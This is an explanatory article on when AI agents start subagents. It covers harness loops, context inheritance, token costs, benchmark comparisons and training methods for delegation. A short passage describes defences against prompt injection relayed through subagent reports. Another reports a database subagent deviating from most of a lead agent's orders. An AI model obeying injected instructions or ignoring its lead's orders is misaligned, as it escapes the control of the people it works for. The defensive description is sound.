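# When AI agents decide to start subagents: how models choose, how the tendency varies, and how operators limit it

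## What is a subagent, and who can decide to start one?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It requests an action, such as reading a file or running a program, receives the result, and chooses the next action, until it has finished its task. A subagent is a separate run of a model that another agent starts to do part of its own task. The agent that starts it is called the lead agent. Starting a subagent is also called spawning it, and handing over the work is called delegation.

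In many current products, the model decides when to delegate, how many subagents to start and what work to give each one. These decisions matter to whoever runs the system because every subagent costs money to run and does most of its work out of the user's sight. Some developers have trained models to delegate. Developers have also used written instructions and enforced limits to restrict delegation.

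### The loop, the harness and the context window

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns that text into actions. The documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent built on the Claude models, includes Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which divides the cycle into five steps:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the request), a list of tools and the conversation so far.
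2. The model answers with text, with requests to use tools, or with both.
3. The harness runs those tools and adds their results to the conversation.
4. The second and third steps repeat. Each round is one turn.
5. When the model produces an answer that requests no tool, the loop ends and the harness delivers the answer.

Anthropic illustrates this with a request to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. In the first turn, the model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. In the second, the model reads the code and the tests. In the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it tells the user in one sentence that the tests pass.

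In this cycle, the model only outputs requests, and the harness carries them out or refuses them. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message and usually tries another approach. The harness handles requests for subagents in the same way, which is why software can limit delegation at all.

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop to ReAct, a 2023 research framework in which a model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. It also cites an experiment by the software company LangChain in which engineers kept the same model and changed only the harness, and the share of tasks completed rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on both the model and the harness, including when a developer reports how "a model" delegates.

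Models read and write tokens, which are fragments of words. The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, up to a fixed number of tokens. Everything in the loop goes into it, including the request, each file the model opens, and each page of test output. Zhu and colleagues compare the window to working memory and note that quality falls well before the window is full, because the model's attention spreads over material it no longer needs. OpenAI, whose programming agent is Codex, gives the same problem as a reason for using subagents. Search results and error logs accumulate in the main conversation and obscure the requirements and decisions it is supposed to hold. A subagent has its own window, so this material accumulates there instead, though whether that is worth the extra tokens depends on the task.

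### One delegation from start to finish

In Claude Code, an agent delegates by calling a tool named Agent, just as it would call any other tool. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers who build the Claude Code loop into their own applications, shows each stage with an example. A programmer defines two kinds of subagent, a code reviewer and a test runner, and then gives the lead agent a single request to review the authentication module for security issues.

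The lead chooses from a list of subagent types, each with a short description of what it is for. The code reviewer's description, for example, is "Expert code review specialist. Use for quality, security, and maintainability reviews." The model matches the request against these descriptions, and they are the main way to steer its choice. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises writing them as triggers ("Reviews code for security issues before commits") rather than job titles ("security expert"). The descriptions also take up room in the lead's context window, and Claude Code shows a warning once an operator's own descriptions pass 15,000 tokens in total. Some types are built in, including a general-purpose subagent and Explore, a read-only subagent for searching code.

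If the model chooses to delegate, it calls the Agent tool, naming the kind of subagent and including a brief that it writes in ordinary language. The harness then puts the brief into a fresh context window and starts a second loop, in which the reviewer searches and reads files for as many turns as it needs. None of those files enters the lead's context window. When the reviewer answers without requesting a tool, its loop ends, and the harness passes that final message to the lead as the result of the call.

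The lead may shorten the report or fold it into a longer answer, so the user may not read the reviewer's own words. Before the lead reads the report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates the harness's messages, because the reviewer may have opened a file containing instructions aimed at the lead. The scan neutralises the imitation but deletes nothing. The report also comes with a header stating that nothing in the report carries the user's authority.

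Each delegation is a named call in the session record, so an operator can count them. The final answer alone doesn't reliably show whether the model delegated the review or did it itself, and Anthropic tells programmers to check the message stream to confirm that it delegated.

### What a subagent inherits

An ordinary subagent starts with little of what the lead has accumulated. Anthropic specifies that the brief is the only channel through which the lead passes on content at the start, so any file path, error message or earlier decision has to be in it. The rest of the starting context comes from the harness:

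| The subagent receives | It does not receive |
|---|---|
| Its own system prompt, with details such as the working directory | The lead's system prompt |
| The brief | The lead's conversation with the user |
| The project's instruction files (in Claude Code, files with the name CLAUDE.md) | Files and tool results that the lead has already read |
| A snapshot of the state of the code repository | The lead's automatically saved memory |
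| The definitions of the tools it may use | Skills (reusable instruction packages) that the lead has loaded, unless its definition lists them |

The left side has exceptions. The built-in Explore subagent skips the project files and the snapshot to save time and money, and an operator can configure a custom subagent to skip most of the project files too.

Suppose the user told the lead earlier that one unprotected web address is public on purpose. A reviewer whose brief omits this will probably report the address as a fault. The reviewer cannot check with the user, because Claude Code doesn't give ordinary subagents the tool for asking the user questions. Zhu and colleagues identify this as the weak point of the arrangement, because the interface between the two agents is a piece of prose whose quality depends on how well the lead writes.

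A rule that an operator places only in the lead's system prompt does not reach the reviewer, which runs without that prompt. The operator has to repeat the rule in the reviewer's definition or in the project files. In unattended runs, the operator can instead use a setting that appends text to every ordinary subagent's prompt.

A fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of the lead's conversation so far, along with the same system prompt, tools and model. As with any other subagent, only its final result enters the lead's context window. Anthropic recommends forks for jobs where a fresh subagent would need too much background to be useful. A fork also costs less than a fresh subagent that needs the same context, because the provider can reuse its stored processing of the text the fork shares with the lead. In recent versions of Claude Code, the model can start forks without being asked,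 but a fork cannot start another fork.

A fork doing the security review would have the remark about the public address, but it would also carry over any wrong assumptions the lead had formed while writing the code. Anthropic lists freedom from such assumptions among the reasons to use a separate reviewer.

### The decisions inside "delegating"

Delegation involves several choices, and different parties can make them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how developers train groups of agents, divides the lead agent's job into five decisions: when to spawn, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. The table uses a slightly different division, which is more convenient for operators because it follows the settings that products offer. The right-hand column shows how Claude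 Code handles each choice.

| Decision | In a security review | Who or what settles it in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to start a subagent | Read the login code directly, or hand it over | The model, by calling the Agent tool or not |
| How many | One reviewer for everything, or one for each service | The model, under a cap on how many run at once |
| How deep | Whether a reviewer may start a checker for each fault it finds | The reviewer's own model, down to a depth that the operator can set |
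| Which model | A cheap one for scanning, a stronger one for strict review | The lead, the subagent's definition or a general setting |
| Which tools | Reading only, or running programs too | The subagent's definition; without one, it gets most of the lead's tools |
| Whether to wait | Carry on with other work, or hold everything until the report arrives | The model in some kinds of session, the harness in others |
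| When to stop | After the first serious fault, or after the last file | The subagent, by giving a final answer; a turn limit, the lead or the user can stop it earlier |

Whether the lead can wait for a subagent it starts depends on the application and its settings. By default, the subagent runs in the background. The Agent tool immediately confirms that the subagent has started, and the findings arrive in a later turn. In applications built on the development kit, the lead can choose to wait when its next step needs the findings. In an ordinary terminal session, it can do so only if the user has turned off the feature that lets it start forks.

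### Four parties who can decide

Take one task, checking a codebase for security faults, and ask who determines that three subagents start work on it.

**A programmer can decide in fixed code.** The program lists the three services in the codebase, starts one subagent for each with the same brief and merges the reports. The subagents are models, but no model chose how many to start. Zhu and colleagues describe frameworks in which the developer lays out the whole procedure as a graph before anything runs, with agents as the nodes and the order of work as the connections. Such a graph can only express a structure that the developer foresaw. A fixed rule can also leave the number of subagents open until run time. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental Codex tool that reads a table and starts one worker for each row, and suggests giving each file or service its own row. The number of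 rows sets the number of workers, but a user or the model still has to fill the table and call the tool.

**The operator** can configure whether delegation is possible at all. The operator is the person or firm that sets up the system, while the user gives it tasks; a developer working alone on a laptop is both. In Open WebUI, a web interface for language models, subagents are off until an administrator enables them, according to Open WebUI's *Sub-agents*. According to OpenAI, developers who use its agent interface turn subagents on for a session, and the harness then supplies the tools for creating, messaging and interrupting them.

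Besides using the switch, the operator of the security review can define a reviewer subagent with read-only tools, or write in the project file that every code review must use one. The model may or may not follow that instruction. Anthropic also describes hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set moments, for checks that should happen without anyone asking.

**The user** can ask for a subagent, for example by typing "Have a separate agent review this code for security issues", one of Anthropic's suggested phrasings, or by requesting three subagents with a topic for each. According to OpenAI's earlier Codex guide, Codex starts subagents only on an explicit request. According to the later version, instructions in the project files can also trigger delegation.

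Some ways of requesting a subagent are more binding than others, and Anthropic's two guides disagree about the effect of naming one in the prompt. In one, Anthropic presents this as a way to guarantee the subagent's use. In the other, which is safer to plan around, Anthropic writes that Claude still decides whether to delegate, and that a user who wants to be sure should select the subagent with an @ sign.

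**The model can decide at run time.** Suppose a user asks for a security review and nobody mentions subagents. The model looks at the code, finds that logins pass through three services and starts a reviewer for each. With two services, it might have started two reviewers or read everything itself. Anthropic says that Claude decides on its own when to start subagents and how many. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's hosted agent product, the model may start them unasked only at Ultra, the highest reasoning setting, and when parallel work would clearly improve speed or quality. At most other settings, the user has to ask for them.

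Real systems combine these arrangements. In SemaClaw, a framework by Zhu and colleagues, a model divides the work into a graph of subtasks, and a conventional scheduler uses fixed code to determine when each one runs. In Claude Code, the operator may define a reviewer subagent, the user may ask for a review, and the model may choose how many reviewers to start.

When two parties specify the same thing, the harness needs an order of precedence, which can differ between settings. In Claude Code, the lead's choice of model in the Agent call overrides the subagent's definition and the operator's general setting by default, though the operator can reverse this with a second setting. For the effort level, meaning how much reasoning the subagent does, the operator's general setting overrides both the definition and the call.

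## When does splitting work among subagents pay?

Delegation can finish a job sooner, keep each subagent's context window short, and let each subagent follow instructions written for its part of the job. But every subagent must read its instructions before starting work, it lacks most of the lead agent's context, and the lead agent can make mistakes when it combines the subagents' reports. Whether delegation helps depends mostly on the task, and since late 2025 researchers have run several controlled comparisons that help identify which tasks benefit.

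### Gains and costs

Subagents can save time by working in parallel. If each of three services takes ten minutes to read, one agent needs half an hour. Three subagents need about ten minutes, plus the time the lead takes to write briefs and read reports. If one subagent takes longer than the others, the whole job takes longer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. Some of that saving came from subagents using several tools at once, which a single agent can also do.

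Separate context windows help accuracy as well as cost, since the files of one service cannot distract the subagent that reviews another.

Specialised instructions are the easiest benefit of subagents to get without one, because a single agent can load the same instructions when it needs them. Anthropic also warns against defining a specialist subagent for everything, since having many options makes the model's automatic choice less reliable.

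On the cost side, knowledge goes missing at every handover. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets this out for a job whose steps each depend on the one before. A single agent that takes k steps pays k × c_step. If the work changes hands h times, the total becomes

k × c_step + Σ (c_comm + c_recon)

where the sum runs over the h handovers. Here c_comm is the cost of passing a message, and c_recon is what the receiver spends on working out what the sender already knew. Each step has to wait for the previous one, so the extra agents save no time to set against the sum. Splitting such a job pays only if a handover brings in something new, such as an observation or a capability that the first agent lacked.

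Errors in combining results are harder to see from outside, because the correct answer may exist somewhere in the record. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined one run of ChatEval, a design in which several agents with assigned roles discuss a problem before the system answers. On 371 school-level maths problems where the first agent gave a clear numerical answer, 36 correct answers had become wrong by the end of the discussion and 6 wrong answers had become correct. A lead agent can lose a correct finding in the same way when it merges reports, even though it isn't holding a debate.

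### Token costs, worked through

An agent's token use grows faster than the number of its tool calls, because the harness sends the whole, growing conversation again each time. Take a base prompt of 10,000 tokens and tool calls that each add 2,000. The model reads 10,000 tokens before its first tool call, 12,000 before its second, and so on. Over n tool calls it reads

10,000n + 1,000n(n − 1)

tokens. For 60 calls that comes to 4.14 million, of which the base prompt accounts for only 600,000.

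If a lead agent divides the 60 calls among six subagents, each makes ten calls and reads 190,000 tokens, for a combined 1.14 million. The lead reads its 10,000-token prompt once to write the briefs and again with the six 1,000-token reports, which adds 26,000 tokens. The total is about 1.17 million, less than a third of what the single agent reads.

Small jobs reverse the result. With four tool calls, direct work takes 52,000 tokens. Giving the job to one subagent takes the same 52,000 plus 21,000 for the lead, or 73,000. (These figures leave out each worker's last reading, when it writes its answer. Including it would raise every total without changing which option is cheaper.)

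Caching lowers the price of these tokens but not their number, because the provider charges less for text whose processing it has stored. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), cached tokens cost 10% of the base input price. The last column below assumes the provider charges the full price the first time an agent reads a token and 10% after that, with no storage fee.

| Job | Who does it | Tokens read | Price with caching, in full-price tokens |
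|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tool calls | One agent | 4,140,000 | 529,200 |
| 60 tool calls | Six subagents and a lead | 1,166,000 | 282,200 |
| 4 tool calls | One agent | 52,000 | 19,600 |
| 4 tool calls | One subagent and a lead | 73,000 | 31,600 |

Caching weakens the case for delegation on both jobs. On the large job, the single agent costs 1.9 times as much as the team, down from 3.6 times without caching, because most of the text it rereads is cached and billed at a tenth of the usual price. On the small job, delegation costs 61% more than direct work, up from 40% without caching.

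The example also assumes that the six parts have nothing in common. In practice, subagents often each have to find out things that a single agent would learn once. The example allows each subagent ten calls. Each could make up to 22 before the team read more than the single agent, or up to 17 before the team cost more at cached prices.

Each prompt cache belongs to one model, so switching models mid-session means paying full price to reprocess the whole conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends using a subagent when part of a job suits a cheaper model.

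The example counts only input tokens, which make up nearly all of the volume. In a pilot reported in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. However, providers usually charge more for each output token than for each input token.

In practice, teams tend to use more tokens than a single agent. In Anthropic's 2025 data, agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports that Anthropic later gave a figure of three to ten times a single agent's use for equivalent tasks, and attributed the increase to duplicated context, coordination messages and summaries. The worked example doesn't reflect this increase because it fixes the number of tool calls at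 60, and a lead with six subagents will probably make many more. The extra tokens are justified only if they produce a better answer or a faster one.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

Using more tokens tends to improve an agent's answers, whether or not it delegates, so a fair test of delegation gives the single agent the same budget as the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this kind in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, each as a single agent and in four team designs, for 260 combinations in total. Tools and prompts stayed the same throughout, and the agents in a team split the same total number of steps that the single agent received.

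The table shows their centralised design, in which a lead agent assigns work to subagents and checks the results. Of the four designs, it is the closest to how products such as Claude Code delegate.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Lead with subagents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Work of an entry-level financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many websites | 31.8% | about 32% | +0.2% |
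| WorkBench | Routine office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs to explain the two extremes. On Finance-Agent, the lead agent assigned one subagent to news and regulation, another to the company's official filings, and a third to the effects on operations. None needed the others' results. A single agent working through the same material ran out of steps before covering enough of it.

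On PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft, and only the third did necessary work. The dependence of each step on the last explains the difference between the two benchmarks. Complexity doesn't, because the researchers scored them almost equally, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

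Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, teams scored 0.3% below the single agent, but results varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any particular task.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grow 17.2-fold when agents work independently and 4.4-fold under a lead, but these figures estimate, from token records, how much extra work coordination failures cause. Measured by failed tasks, errors grow only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold. It is still plausible that errors grow more when agents work independently, because the system joins their outputs without comparing them. Independent agents succeeded on 37% of tasks on average, against 46% for a team with a lead and 47% for a single agent.

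The researchers also looked for a rule that operators could apply. In their statistical model, adding agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four team designs would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark. But each pairing was tested on only 20 tasks, so the margin of error was about 20 percentage points either way. The interaction behind the threshold was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for results from the same benchmark being related. And the rule didn't hold for the lead-and-subagents design on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent solved only 34% of tasks and the team did worse.

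The full statistical model picks the best design for 87% of held-out combinations. In the current version of the paper, those combinations come from benchmarks also used to fit the model, and it predicts success rates much less accurately on a new benchmark. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary for general readers of an earlier version, gives the figure as 87% of unseen tasks, which overstates the current result.

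Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to products in late 2026. Budgets averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so each agent in a team had few tokens to use. The strongest models it tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which several generations of models have since replaced.

Later work mostly supports the sceptical side. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with teams on questions that require linking several facts, using three model families and equal budgets of reasoning tokens. Single agents did as well as the teams or better. The paper offers a theoretical reason based on the data processing inequality, which implies that a message cannot contain more information about a question than the text its writer drew on. An agent that works from another agent's summary therefore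 has at most as much information as an agent that has the full text.

That argument depends on the single agent making full use of everything in its context window, which becomes less realistic as the window fills. It also doesn't cover subagents that read material the lead has never seen, which is what most research subagents do.

Fu and colleagues compared six published team designs with a single agent on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout and running every test three times. Five of the six designs scored lower overall than the single agent, by 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points. One of these, ChatEval, scored slightly lower while using 4.34 times as many tokens. The exception was EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' instructions. It scored about 3 points higher than the single agent and used 1.27 times as many tokens. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the only tool was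 a Python interpreter, so subagents had little opportunity to gather information.

The same researchers got a different result on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching, opening files and using tools. Jarvis, a design that plans a task, assigns the parts to executors and writes up the results, solved 46.7% of the tasks, while the single agent solved 37.6%. Jarvis also used 28% fewer tokens. On the ten-benchmark suite, it had trailed by more than 7 points. The GAIA result comes from a single run and the gap is 15 tasks, but it fits the pattern seen on Finance-Agent.

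Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service conversations with a simulated user, a setting Kim and colleagues had not tested. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. Each team of agents had a lead that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and a policy adviser. The team scored 28 points lower than a single agent on average, and it did worse in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and domain that passed basic validity checks. In the two pairings where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. When the researchers removed the team's token limit, it at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

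This is weaker evidence against delegation than it appears. The lead agent in Yang and Shi's team planned without seeing the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of the lead's orders to change records. Yang and Shi disclose this as a departure from their registered plan, and they had built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. Their results partly reflect the harm done when a lead agent writes briefs about tools it doesn't know, which can also happen in real products.

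Studies also differ on how many agents are useful. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while a stronger model did best with fewer in one of the team designs. They also found that the number of turns rose faster than the number of agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), by contrast, reports that performance continues to improve up to 128 agents. In its system, no lead agent assigns jobs. Agents publish findings to a shared datastore and pick up those left by others. The paper attributes the poor scaling of other designs to agents reading too much of each other's output.

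*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) gives an optimum of about eight agents for building web applications, but that number minimizes tokens per agent. Total token use, which is what an operator pays for, kept rising as agents joined.

All these experiments apply one design to every task. A model that delegates only when the task resembles Finance-Agent would get the gains and avoid most of the losses, so the poor averages are weak evidence of how a model that chooses well would perform.

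### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's research system of June 2025 was an early case of a model choosing how many subagents to start. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research, started subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, read their findings and decided whether to start more. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. In Anthropic's example, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found the answers by splitting the list among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one item at a time, and failed.

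Willison (2025), a programmer who had been sceptical of such systems, wrote that the account had changed his mind. But the 90.2% does not come from a comparison at equal budgets. Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. It concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. This is an advantage on large searches, because a single agent can't always use as many before its context window fills up. But these results don't show that dividing the work is better than having one agent use the same number of tokens.

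Anthropic also reported that the lead agent's early briefs were too vague. When the lead told subagents only to research "the semiconductor shortage", one studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. More detailed briefs, with an objective and clear boundaries for each subagent, reduced the duplication.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a much smaller gain with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 2.8% higher on BrowseComp when it could start subagents than in the best single-agent runs. Anthropic does not state whether the 2.8% is in percentage points or a relative change, or how many tokens each setup used. The 90.2% and 2.8% figures come from different tests and models, so they do not show that the benefit of subagents has declined.

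One plausible reason for the small margin is that single agents had gained other ways to save space in the context window. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter tool results before reading them, its BrowseComp accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. It reached 84% in a setup where it could summarise its own earlier context. Subagents therefore have to be compared with these other methods.

### Cognition's objection

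The day before Anthropic published its account, Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, advised developers against multi-agent systems altogether. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a lead agent that splits the work of cloning Flappy Bird between two subagents. The one building the background misreads its brief and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario, and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The lead then has to combine two parts that don't fit.

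Copying the whole conversation to both subagents would prevent the misreading, but Yan argues that it would not be enough. Each subagent still makes choices, about visual style for example, without seeing the other's. His principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. He recommended a single agent working in one continuous thread, with a second model to compress the history on very long jobs. He noted that Claude Code at the time mostly used subagents to answer questions and did not let them write code in parallel.

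Cosine, another maker of programming agents, replied in *You Should Build Multi-Agents* that its product, AutoPM, already coordinated several specialised agents and delivered finished code. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it doesn't address how parallel agents avoid conflicting choices. LangChain's reply was more useful. According to a summary by Plushcap, it argued that Cognition and Anthropic largely agreed. Anthropic's subagents mostly read while Cognition's mostly wrote, and reading is much easier to do in parallel. Anthropic had similarly noted that most coding involves fewer truly parallel tasks than research does.

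In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that by April 2026 Cognition had begun running several agents on one job, with only one allowed to make changes. The others search, review or advise. He maintains that agents that make changes in parallel still see little real use. He argues that demonstrations in which teams of agents built a web browser or a C compiler worked because those projects have a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

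His main example is a reviewer that sees the finished code but none of the conversation that led to it. On code written by Devin, it finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, and Cognition classes about 58% of them as severe. Yan says the reviewer works best without shared context because it can then question the user's instructions and has less context to process. So missing context, the basis of his objection in 2025, helps when the job is to criticise. These are Cognition's own figures, and Yan gives none for a reviewer that shares the context.

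Anthropic's guidance for a newer model, *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, however, tells developers to remove instructions to verify work with a subagent. It says the model already checks its own work, so the extra checking wastes tokens without improving quality. Anthropic publishes no measurements for this either. Both positions may be right for their own products, but the value of a fresh reviewer evidently depends on how well the first agent checks its own work.

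Devin can also act as a manager that splits a larger job among child agents. Yan writes that Cognition had to correct managers that gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, treated the children as if they had the same context, and did not pass one child's discoveries to the others. He described the same communication failures in 2025, but Cognition now treats them as problems that training and better prompts can reduce.

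### Task properties that favour delegation

The properties in the table predict whether subagents will help, and they provide a standard for judging a model's choice to delegate.

| Property | Favours subagents | Favours direct work |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Each part can proceed without the others' results | Each step needs the full result of the one before |
| Size | Each part takes many tool calls | The whole job takes a handful |
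| Kind of work | Subagents read and report | Several agents would change the same files |
| Context | A short brief and a short report are enough | The work relies on details from the whole conversation |
| Checking | The lead can test or compare what comes back | Combining the results needs many small judgements of taste |
| Room for improvement | A single agent runs out of space or often fails | A single agent already does well |

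The evidence is strongest for dependence between subtasks, because Kim and colleagues found large effects in opposite directions with the budget held equal. For size, the arithmetic favors splitting larger tasks but gives no universal cut-off, because the cut-off depends on prompt length and the price of cached tokens. Anthropic's rule of thumb for Claude Code is to use subagents when there are ten or more files to explore, or three or more independent pieces of work. Its research system used a finer scale: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. These numbers come from Anthropic's experience with its own products, and it has not published tests of them.

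The evidence for the distinction between reading and writing comes mainly from developers' reports. The controlled results are consistent with it, since Finance-Agent consists largely of reading, and fixing software showed a small loss. However, no experiment here varied only whether the work was reading or writing. The last row is the least certain as a numerical rule because of the weaknesses of the 45% threshold.

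Saving time can justify delegation even when the other properties are neutral. The equal-budget studies scored accuracy and token use, so they didn't count finishing early as a benefit. A user who needs a security review within ten minutes may reasonably pay for three reviewers, even if they find the same faults as one would. The user or operator decides how much the time saved is worth, and a model can take that into account only if they tell it or if its training penalized time and token use.

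Some of the properties are also hidden at the start. The lead may have to read part of the login code before it can tell that the code involves three separate services. It can then be right for the lead to start the work itself and delegate later, even though the finished job looks as if it should have been split from the first turn.

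## How are models trained to decide when and how widely to delegate?

A model may delegate because of instructions in its prompt or because it learned to in training. Developers teach delegation mainly through two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded runs in which a capable agent handled the task well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

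Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published the most detailed account of training a commercial model to start subagents. Other research groups have trained lead agents by different methods. In each case, the developers tested their own system.

### The decision as a formula

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, give a general form of the problem. At each step the lead agent can use a tool itself, delegate a piece of work, or finish by giving its answer. The rule by which it picks an action, given everything that has happened in the run so far, is its policy, written π. Training searches for the policy that maximises

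E[ 1{Success(G)} − λ · Cost(τ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- G is the user's goal, and 1{Success(G)} equals 1 if the run achieves it and 0 if it does not.
- τ is the trajectory, meaning the full record of the run's actions and their results.
- Cost(τ) is what the run used up. It can count tokens, tool calls, waiting time or money.
- λ is the weight the developer puts on cost. At λ = 0.02 per dollar, spending a dollar is as bad as losing two percentage points of success.
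- E is the average over many runs, since the same policy can produce different runs on the same task.

Two invented jobs show how λ changes the best choice. In the first, subagents raise the chance of success but cost more. In the second, they save money, as they did on the 60-call job in the token arithmetic, but the handovers lose some information.

| Job | Choice | Chance of success | Cost | Score at λ = 0.02 | Score at λ = 0.10 |
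|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security review | Direct work | 60% | $1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Security review | Three subagents | 75% | $4 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Large search | Direct work | 80% | $5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Large search | Six subagents | 72% | $3 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

For the security review, subagents score higher at the low cost weight, and direct work scores higher at the high one. The two tie at λ = 0.05, where the subagents' 15 extra points of success exactly offset their extra $3. For the large search, direct work scores higher until λ reaches 0.04, and above that the subagent team does because it is cheaper. Weighting cost more heavily therefore doesn't always teach a model to start fewer subagents.

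The developer's choice of what Cost(τ) measures matters as much as λ. If it measures minutes instead of dollars, the three reviewers may finish sooner than one agent working alone, in which case no value of λ would favour direct work.

### The run that never happened

The formula scores whole runs, but a model has to learn from individual decisions. Zhang, in the May 2026 survey of orchestration traces (records of every spawn, message, tool call and result in a multi-agent run), writes the value of one spawning decision as

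E[R | history, spawn] − E[R | history, no spawn]

where R is the final score and the history is everything in the run up to that point. Once the lead has started a subagent, the run contains no information about the second term. If a reviewer finds the fault in the login code, the lead might have found it alone, and the record of the run cannot settle the question.

Comparing past runs that used subagents with past runs that didn't doesn't reliably show whether delegation helped, because the two groups started from different situations. Suppose a model delegates 100 hard tasks and solves 50, then works directly on 100 easy tasks and solves 90. Delegation looks harmful, even if the model would have solved only 30 of the hard tasks by itself.

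Zhang's claim is conditional, because the trainer cannot identify the value from the runs alone unless they include both choices or the trainer makes further assumptions. Common training methods supply some comparisons between the two choices. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each attempt with the group's average. If five of eight attempts begin by delegating and three begin with direct work, the trainer has evidence about the opening decision. By the tenth turn, though, each attempt has its own history, so few like-for-like comparisons remain. Comparisons also disappear if the model settles on one choice, because then all eight attempts delegate or none do.

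A trainer could copy the run at every decision and continue it both ways, but ten such decisions would produce 1,024 runs. Zhang estimates that one run on the scale of the largest published swarms can already cost one to several orders of magnitude more than a short single-agent run, before the trainer repeats it eight times for GRPO. The trainer could instead train a second model to predict the score of the branch not taken, but Zhang found no published method that does this for spawning.

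Long runs add a related problem. If a run of 1,500 steps receives one final score and the trainer spreads it evenly, a routine file search gets the same credit as the remark that exposed a fatal flaw in the plan. Zhang argues for both problems informally, without proofs. The study Dr. MAS provides some experimental support for the second. It found that training became unstable when researchers applied GRPO unchanged to groups of agents.

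### Five decisions and the gap at stopping

Zhang collected 84 works up to 4 May 2026 and sorted the training methods by which of the lead's five decisions they address.

1. When to spawn. Kimi K2.5 rewards the lead for starting subagents during part of its training. AgentSpawn uses a learned estimate of a task's complexity to trigger a spawn, and HALO searches through possible spawning decisions as a chess program searches through moves.
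2. Whom to delegate to. Puppeteer trains a central evaluator to judge the lead's choices while the subagents stay fixed. ParaManager puts subagents and ordinary tools in one list of options, so that the lead can learn when a plain tool call is enough.
3. How to communicate. C3 replaces individual messages with alternatives and estimates how much each original message contributed. Agent Q-Mix learns which agents should exchange messages in each round.
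4. How to combine the results. M-GRPO trains a main agent to continue its work from the subagents' summaries. Context-Folding adjusts a subagent's reward by about 0.2 according to whether it kept to its assigned scope.
5. When to stop. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains this decision.

The systems in the survey stop when an external checker confirms the answer or when the run reaches a fixed number of steps. Outside training, a checker that knows the right answer is rarely available, so the lead agent has to judge whether another subagent is worth starting. Zhang suggests adding a stop action to an existing lead agent and training it on a score that subtracts cost.

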